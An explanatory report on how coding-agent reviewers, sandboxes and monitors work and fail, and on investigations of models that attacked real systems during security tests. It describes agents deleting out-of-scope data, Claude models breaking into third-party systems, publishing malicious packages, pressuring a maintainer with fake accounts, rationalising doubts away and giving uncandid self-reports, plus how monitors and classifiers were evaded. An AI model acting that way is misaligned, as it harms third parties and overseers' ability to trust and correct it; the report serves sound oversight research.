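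A more capable reviewer did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's usual reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, although OpenAI had found that stronger models were better at recognising risk and the user's intent. Misses in Claude Code fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to carry out the second stage of review, and Claude Code blocks an action when no verdict arrives. Switching to Opus 5.5 also raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

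Seeing tool outputs helped reviewers only when the user's limits were clear. When nine models took the same test, their average miss rate was 58% without the outputs and 62% with them. When the request stated the scope, the rate was 9% without the outputs and 2% with them. The difference was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, because a reviewer can't tell from the number alone who owns the job. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs from its classifier therefore does little harm when a request is vague, but it can prevent the classifier from enforcing a limit the user has stated.

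Codex's reviewer made another kind of error by approving actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with stated limits, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated highly risky but approved 16 of the 30 it rated moderately risky. This fits OpenAI's aim of stopping serious harm, but a user who tells Codex to leave a colleague's files alone can't rely on the reviewer to enforce the instruction when the damage looks limited.

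Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. None of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the added sentence, whereas 91 of 384 runs with the original requests had ended with out-of-scope changes. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect on a different benchmark, where removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. They warn that a benchmark that spells out the limits may only test whether the agent can follow the text. Yang and colleagues also took the added sentences from the answers in the benchmark they used, so the stated limits were always complete. In practice, a user who has forgotten that colleagues share the server would not think to exclude their branches.

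### Approval fatigue

Both companies say they replaced the user with a model mainly because of approval fatigue, which sets in when people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the decline during the testers' sessions suggests that repetition does make people less attentive.

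Users also switch prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows certain shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

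Evidence from outside the two companies supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect on the user's files clear. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains. Fewer prompts would not solve this second problem, and neither would a reviewer that can't see the script.

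### The case for relying on a sandbox

The programmer Simon Willison has objected to model-based protection since before auto mode existed. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) argued that running coding agents in a sandbox is the only credible answer to prompt injection. He assumes that anyone who can place text in an agent's context may control what it does next. An attacker can then steal data if the agent has access to private information, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Blocking outgoing connections removes the last condition whatever the attacker writes, whereas an attacker facing a detector that usually works can keep trying until something gets through.

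In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), Willison applied the argument to the new product, writing that he still wanted a robust sandbox by default that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Results from Yang and colleagues give some support to his concern about unpredictability. When Claude Code's default classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

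Both companies reply that users do not keep strict limits in place. Anthropic argues that users must reconfigure a sandbox for each new capability, and that any task requiring network access weakens the isolation. OpenAI points out that frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer protects them.

Approval fatigue is a stronger argument against manual approval than against sandboxes, because a sandbox also reduces approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox made review unnecessary for 9,280 actions, and the reviewer handled 717 of the remaining 720 without involving the user. The dispute is about the actions that need to leave the sandbox for the agent to finish its work.

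After Anthropic published its larger tests, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through and asked for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded in most runs. Willison (2026) again concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that only a sandbox is safe against a determined attacker.

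A classifier that stops 83% of an agent's honest mistakes prevents most of the damage from them, because the agent isn't looking for ways past the classifier. An attacker will look for them, so a miss rate measured on fixed examples can badly understate the danger. It is less clear whether reviewers protect against misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic argues that auto mode would have added a layer of defence in the cybersecurity incidents its models caused, while OpenAI says its reviewer can't handle scheming.

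Users can combine a reviewer with a sandbox. Codex does so by design, since its reviewer only handles requests to leave the sandbox, and Claude Code's sandbox works alongside auto mode. A Codex user who wants only the sandbox's fixed limits can set the agent never to ask for approval. Nothing then goes to the reviewer, and the agent has to finish the task inside the sandbox or report that it can't.

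## Agents that run on the user's own model access

OpenAI and Anthropic each make both a coding agent and the models it normally runs on. Many other agents come without a model, so the user supplies access to one. The user may enter an API key, a secret code that lets software query a provider's models at the user's expense, or connect an account on a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. The user can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own hardware. The agent's loop works the same way in each case, but the people who can watch, review and stop it differ.

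### How OpenHands rates its own actions

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that works with models from many providers. In the examples in its *Security & Action Confirmation*, the user sets an API key, a model name and, if necessary, the address where the software sends its queries. The user can switch models by changing these settings.

A security analyzer rates an action's risk as low, medium, high or unknown, and a confirmation policy sets which ratings make the agent pause for the user's approval. By default, these are high and unknown. The analyzer can't block actions itself, and users can leave it out.

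According to its architecture documentation, OpenHands's standard analyzer relies on risk ratings from the agent's own model. OpenHands adds a required risk field to every tool that can change something, the model fills in the field as it writes the tool call, and the analyzer reads the value back. Elsewhere, OpenHands describes the analyzer as a separate model that reviews each action, but no second model is involved. The rating is a self-audit in a single reply, the format in which GPT-5 was worst at telling its own broken patches from its working ones. One demonstration in the documentation asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark the command as high risk. If text in the conversation can raise a rating, text planted by an attacker could presumably lower one.

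OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated and offers additional analyzers that use fixed rules to search for known dangers, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. These analyzers cost nothing to run, but they don't check anything beyond 30,000 characters and miss commands disguised with look-alike letters from other alphabets. When a user combines several analyzers, the highest risk rating applies. The documentation does not list deleting branches on a server among the dangers, so the agent in the branch example might pause only if its own model rated the deletion as high risk.

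### One key for the agent and its reviewers

Some agents make separate review calls, often with the same key. Tiigi's *Dom* (2026) is a small open-source coding agent that needs one Anthropic key. The main agent, normally Claude Sonnet 4.6, shares that key with five helpers that run on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Three of them look for bugs, run tests and search for security problems. A fourth compares the result with the user's original request, which the software saved word for word at the start, and the fifth maintains the agent's long-term memory. If the agent changes files, it can't finish until all five helpers have run.

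Saving the user's request is useful because the reviewers then don't have to rely on the agent's summary of it. But the reviewers start only when the agent treats the task as done. Only fixed rules can stop a command before it runs, so the reviewers would see a mistaken branch deletion only after it happened.

When the user supplies a single API key, the agent and its reviewers depend on the same account and usually on the same company's models, which may share errors. The agent and a reviewer can also be the same model. If Claude Code's usual reviewing model is unavailable from the user's provider, or the user's organisation has excluded it, the tool normally falls back on the model that runs the session. A fresh copy of the agent's model then reviews the agent's actions.

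The user also pays for each review call. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging customers on its consumer and Team plans for Claude Code's reviewer. On Enterprise plans, and for users with an API key or a cloud account, separate review calls still count towards usage. A maker that doesn't sell model access can't waive this cost, so it has a reason to prefer checks that need no extra call. OpenHands' self-rating is free because it needs no extra call, but the reviewer is not independent of the agent.

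Users can switch off much of this protection. They can set OpenHands never to ask for confirmation, and they can run Dom without its sandbox. Agents from the large companies also allow this, and 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

### Defaults that depend on the channel

The same agent software can have different default safeguards depending on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic brought Claude Code's auto mode to three cloud platforms in June 2026, but users there had to opt in. In August, auto mode became the default on consumer and Team plans but remained optional for Enterprise, API and cloud platform users. Someone who read about the new default and then ran Claude Code through a company's cloud account could have had less protection than they expected.

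By late November, Anthropic had removed most of this difference. Interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode on every plan and provider. The main exceptions are:

- Organisations configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode.
- On the cloud platforms, auto mode works only with certain recent Claude models. A session with any other model starts in manual mode.
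- Unattended runs and programs built on Anthropic's developer kit also start in manual mode. With nobody there to answer, the software refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve it.

The channel can also determine where the review happens. Claude Code increasingly has the server that supplies the model check actions as part of the model request. A company's own gateway for model traffic may drop the review request or the result, in which case Claude Code makes its own review calls. If the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action.

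### Who can see and stop a deletion

Suppose a user runs OpenHands on a laptop with a key from a model provider and asks it to clean up the old branches. OpenHands has to send the list of branches to the provider before the model can write the delete command. The user has also connected a service from the security company Gray Swan that can rate actions for OpenHands. This service requires its own key and receives the conversation history and the pending action.

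| | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation, the commands and their results, and the branches on the server | The model, the reviewers, the confirmation policy and the software itself | Any command that the policy holds for approval, or the whole run |
| Agent's maker | Possibly nothing, unless the software sends data back or the maker also supplies the model access | The defaults in the next release | Nothing in this run |
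| Model provider | The request, the branch list, the delete command and any output that the software returns | The hosted model and the provider's own filters | The model's next reply, but not a command it has already returned |
| Gray Swan, during the run | The conversation history and the pending command | Its risk rating | The command, but only if the user's policy asks for approval at that rating and the user refuses |
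| An investigator, after the run | The records that others hand over, and the server if its owner allows it | Nothing | Nothing |

The provider sees only what passes through the model. If the delete command prints a short confirmation, the provider receives the confirmation but can't tell that a colleague has lost a week of work. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to detect, in which an agent installs a malicious package that secretly sends out the user's credentials as it installs. The transcript may contain only the install command and a success message, while the receiving server has a record of the credentials. The researchers therefore recorded all traffic between agent and model in their tests, but used separate programs to check files, databases and receiving servers for actual harm.

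The agent's maker may know even less. OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, excludes the provider's handling of data from the scope of its security policy. It also warns that its permission prompts only keep users informed and do not isolate the agent. The maker may hear of the lost branches only if someone reports them. A maker that never receives its users' transcripts also can't compare harm in manual and automatic sessions, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. Anthropic could do this because it makes the agent, runs the models and had access to the sessions its safety systems flagged.

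With a local model, no provider can refuse a harmful request, suspend an account or notice that the same attack is hitting many users. There is also no second copy of the conversation, so an investigator has to rely on the user's own log.

*Flynn* (2026), a small agent that runs on hosted or local models, is designed to make such a log trustworthy. It adds each event to an append-only record and signs the record cryptographically. Anyone with the record can check whether it has changed since it was signed. The signature can't show that the software recorded every event, and the user, who controls the machine, could have modified the software before the run.

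### What providers keep

By default, providers keep their copies of a conversation only briefly. OpenAI generally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for API inputs and outputs. Both companies can keep data longer if the law requires it, and Anthropic also does so when it needs the data to enforce its usage policy. If an investigation begins two months after an incident, the provider may already have deleted its copy.

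Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't normally store their prompts and responses. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that a conversation triggered a warning but no longer have the text. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI has designed a system to detect risky patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or encrypted with the customer's keys. This could help with agents, because each step of a harmful run may look harmless on its own.

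Business customers' records can also last far longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default storage period of six years for transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines. Anthropic's compliance service doesn't capture these sessions under zero data retention, so a customer has to choose between withholding the data from the provider and having the provider preserve evidence.

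### A safety result belongs to a pairing

When a user changes the model in an agent, the agent is no longer the same system that was tested. In 2026, several groups varied either the model or the software around it, called the harness, while keeping the other fixed. *HarnessSafe* (2026) used 328 cases in which an attacker's text enters an agent's memory, skills or tools and takes effect during a later, harmless task. Feng and colleagues gave agents 212 software tasks that contained a risk. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), Bai, Duan and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 128 simulated office and administration workflows. The table shows how often the agents did something they should not have.

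| Study | Kept fixed | Varied | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessSafe | Claude Code | 6 models | 1.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 54.3% (MiniMax M2.5) |
| Feng and colleagues | Claude Code | 9 models | 20.9% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 95.5% (Qwen3.5-4B) |
| Feng and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 5 harnesses | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) |
| Bai and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 3 harnesses | 12.6% (Nanobot) | 54.7% (OpenClaw) |

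The rates are not comparable between studies. Feng and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, so the share of harmful runs could be as low as a quarter of the rate shown. They included only tasks whose harmless version the agent had completed all four times. Otherwise, a model could have looked safe because it could not do the work.

The user may not notice that a new model is less safe if it handles harmless tasks equally well. In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each reliably completed 97.2% of the harmless tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm in 24.3% of the risky tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 63.6%. The safest model can also differ between harnesses. Bai and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 was the safest of the models they tested in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

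Part of the explanation is that the harness, Codex, tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the user asked for a software release that would let anyone download internal customer support files. Kimi K3, running in Codex, recognised that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that it had been told to work autonomously and could not ask for approval, so it published the release. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. The researchers had turned off Codex's approval requests, so the example doesn't show what would happen with the normal settings.

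Recognising a risk often didn't prevent an attack in Bai and colleagues' tests either. GLM-5.2 identified the danger in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, yet 54.7% of the attacks succeeded. This means that in at least 46.9% of the runs, the attack succeeded even though the model identified the danger.

A mismatch between model and harness can also damage the model's reasoning. The attacks in *HarnessSafe* succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.0% of cases in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. Claude Code drops the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models each time it resends the conversation, which may account for some of the difference. Feng and colleagues chose not to test OpenAI's models in Claude Code for this reason. A user who moved an OpenAI model from Codex to Claude Code would face the same problem, probably without seeing an error message.

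Safety results for a model alone don't carry over reliably to agents. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the model to comply. The method succeeded on 2% of requests to the model alone and on 38% to 60% when the model ran in an agent harness. Some other combinations of model and harness were no less safe than the model alone, so developers can't apply a standard correction to the model's results.

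Which model is more capable depends on the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 63 difficult command-line tasks. With the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. With PI, a much simpler harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

HarnessSafe and the study by Feng and colleagues switched off the products' permission checks, so their results don't show how far a built-in reviewer would reduce these differences. But tests of a reviewer also apply to particular pairings of model and product. Trajectory Labs found that Claude models resisted nearly every prompt injection even without auto mode. A user who runs a weaker model in Claude Code loses that resistance and relies much more on the remaining safeguards.

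### What users and outsiders gain

A user who supplies the model access can also choose the reviewer. OpenHands users can connect Gray Swan or write their own analyzer, and Claude Code users can now choose which model reviews the agent's actions. A different company has no stake in the agent's reputation, but using its reviewer means that one more company receives the user's conversations.

A local model keeps the conversations private, and it need not be less safe than a hosted one. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on two of their own graphics processors. In the four harnesses where they tested both models, it caused harm in 45% to 52% of tasks, compared with 56% to 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety depends heavily on which local model is used, since the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B caused harm in at least 89% of tasks in every harness.

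Some of the researchers on that study work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Others can check the comparison, because the researchers have published their code and tasks, and anyone can buy access to the hosted models and download the open ones. Repeating the whole study would be expensive, since it comprised 86,496 runs and more than nine billion tokens (the units of text that models process). Li and colleagues used all their models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models, and released 6,204 scored transcripts that others can examine without paying for new runs.

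Outsiders who buy their own access don't depend on the goodwill of the company they are testing. When the evaluator METR investigated a 2026 incident, by contrast, the company under review supplied the model access. But simulated attacks from an ordinary account still pass through the provider's abuse monitoring, and the provider could restrict the account. The provider can also change a hosted model before a test is repeated, while a downloaded open-weight model stays the same. Purchased access covers only released models, so outsiders can't use it to test models that companies keep internal. It also doesn't let them read the transcript of a past incident.

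## Incidents in which the developer first believed the model's account

The company that ran an agent usually holds the transcript, so it is often the first to interpret what the agent did. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It said the models had taken those systems for part of a simulation, and its main evidence was the models' written reasoning. Six weeks later, after testing that reasoning, Anthropic withdrew the explanation.

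### Four tests that reached real systems

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. No prompt specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full abilities.

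| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | The computing budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's and downloaded user records; in the most aggressive run, deleted a user account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
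| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a third party's system after its assigned target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The Opus 4.6 version had made its own target unreachable by mistake. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going. Largely for that reason, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, and it is most concerned about Mythos 5.

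### The July explanation and its withdrawal

Anthropic started looking through its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A week later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had ruled out internet access, so Anthropic considered it arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

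The same report gave reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It took the date as a sign of staging, but the date was correct. Anthropic criticised how far the model had gone, but still described it as holding a false belief.

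Anthropic also drew some optimism from the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic later restarted the model many times from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model could have continued indefinitely.

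By the end of August, Anthropic had partly revised its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as a preliminary finding, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. It also attributed the incidents partly to the test set-up. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

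The September assessment went further. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two failures in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic attributed the earlier reading to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which was reasonable because the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The July account of what the models did has largely held up, but its explanation of their motives relied on the models' statements about their own beliefs, the least certain part of the record.

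### What the searches missed

Before its July report, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test runs, but the search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR. It contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and was the earliest of the four. Having to assemble a complete set of files for the external review therefore improved the record before the reviewers reported anything.

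Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Filtering for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude read those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is useful but limited evidence that the method works, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The first stage would also have missed harm in any transcript that showed no signs of internet access. The model that read the transcripts came from the same family as the agents that produced them, so it may have been susceptible to the same arguments, although it did flag the Mythos 5 run.

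### Asking Mythos 5 about its own run

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. Researchers showed every tool output from the run to separate instances of the model, one at a time and without the earlier conversation, and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The instances judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It attributed the output to the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%.

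The research model spent a long time debating whether its surroundings were real, and during that period it read 31% of the evidence as real, while separate instances of it read 66% that way. This result fits the experiments on self-attribution bias, in which a model judged an action more accurately in a new context, but two features of the comparison probably widen the gap. The researchers asked the separate instances a direct question but scored the original run on what the model happened to write. The separate instances also had not read the false statement about internet access, which gave the model in the original run some reason to expect a simulation.

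The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded each answer. The run had 1,881 actions, and the software condensed the run's history twice.

| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged a possible real impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the model decided to publish the package | Up to about 88% |
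| Around action 250 | About 15% |
| After the software first condensed the history, including when the model published the package | Near zero |
| After the software condensed the history again | About 40%, then about 30% |

A person who asked for a self-report when the package went out would have received some of the least candid answers of the run. The evidence had grown stronger by then, so new information can't explain the decline in candor. Anthropic concludes that the accumulated context biased the model. Candor rose after the second condensation, perhaps because the shorter history left out some of the arguments the model had built up, but Anthropic did not establish this.

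The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. It was also slightly less likely to admit harm right after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic calls neither effect large, and the second could easily be noise. But a developer who asks an agent to report on itself usually reads the report, and the model's answers were less candid when it had not been told that the operators wouldn't read them.

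Pressing the model for consistency made matters worse. When it conceded a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then declared that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the model said there was a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers pointed out that it had promised not to take this step against a real target, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

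Opus 4.7 reacted differently to questions, saying in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. Asking who had granted permission seems to have been more productive than asking whether permission existed. When confronted about its bias, the research model also conceded at least part of the point in every answer, and in 28% it changed its mind and concluded that its surroundings were real.

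### Changing the evidence

A model's answers to questions may have little to do with why it acts, so Anthropic edited the transcripts, restarted the model from the edited point and observed what it did next.

In one test, the researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that it was dealing with a real system. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45% regardless of the evidence it had seen. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because if the model had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

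The July explanation was partly right, however. The model's belief about whether its environment was real did affect its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers added one line stating outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

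A reminder of the task's limits became less effective as the model took more turns after it. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came right before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model runs. A user who tells an agent at the start of a long job to leave colleagues' branches alone can't assume that the instruction will be as effective hours later. A check that restates the limit before each risky command may work better.

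Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real. The descriptions also suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", for 4% of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. The tool can invent content, and the descriptions that suggest rationalisation may only restate the visible text, since the model was writing out a justification.

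### How far Anthropic trusts its methods

Anthropic acknowledges that each method has a weakness. Reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions both assume that the model knows why it acted and says so honestly, and small changes in wording altered the answers. An edited replay starts from a transcript that already contains harmful actions, so the model may just be continuing the pattern. Language models graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every grade. They are more confident in differences between conditions, such as 13% versus 27%, than in either figure alone.

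Of all these methods, Anthropic still trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That kind of evidence misled Anthropic in July. In September, the researchers compared the model's statements with things the model could not control, such as the judgements of separate instances and the effects of edited evidence. This exposed the problem, which a closer reading of the reasoning might have missed because the reasoning was consistent for most of the run.

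It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But when questioned, it gave contradictory answers, so at least one was not an honest report of its beliefs. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

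### Monitors replayed on the transcripts

Anthropic also tested whether two of its existing reviewers would have caught the first three incidents. It gave the recorded actions to the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode and to an offline monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts afterwards.

| Reviewer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode classifier | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
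| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident after the model had described the harm |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the most serious incident. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. The auto mode classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, so it could not have been misled in this way.

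In the research model's run, by contrast, the offline monitor depended on the model's reasoning, where the model had recognised and described the harm it had caused. The calls and results alone gave little indication that a real company was involved. The auto mode classifier let most of the run through, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier is instructed not to block intended exercises.

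Removing the reasoning would therefore fix one miss and probably create another. A developer could use the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags, but the replays don't show how many harmless actions the version without reasoning would flag.

Other reviewers did well in the replays, but for reasons that limit what the results mean. The filters in Anthropic's released models flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, but many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet. Testers switch these filters off because they also flag the exercise itself. New monitors that detect attempts to leave a sandbox caught the incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, when it knew what to look for. After a block, Mythos 5 often continued the attack with a similar action, which was also blocked. Anthropic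 saw only simple variations, but it ran few of these replays.

Nobody was using reviewers of this kind during the tests. Anthropic admitted in August that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents at several organisations that summer had different technical causes, but that a lack of monitoring was the common failure.

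### METR's review of the four incidents

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents.

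In October, METR reviewed a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had only the report's internal version to work from (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although nothing was removed and METR kept its conclusions. A review on these terms can test whether a company's argument is coherent, but it would not have exposed Anthropic's July mistake in reading the transcripts.

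Outsiders can examine one of the four incidents for themselves, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. It ran one security exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

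The internet access in this case was deliberate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. In its first account in August, AISI wrote that it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had answered the same question about its own incidents within a week.

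AISI and Anthropic each investigated the AISI incident and published their results together on October 23. AISI had designed the test and so had an interest in an explanation that focused on the model, while Anthropic had made the model and could have pointed to the test. Each accepted some of the blame. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's statement that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and Anthropic's description of the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

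The two reviews were separate but not fully independent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed findings as they worked.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the incident | Designed and ran the test | Made the model |
| Transcripts | Unredacted for a small number of researchers | Unredacted for a small number of researchers |
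| Models available for comparison | Claude and GPT models, with their full reasoning and without security filters | Its own models, including internal ones |
| Knowledge of how Mythos 5 was trained | Little | Full records |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the most severe transcript in depth, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits. AISI focused on the most severe transcript and built experiments around it.

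### Attacking while calling the attack harmful

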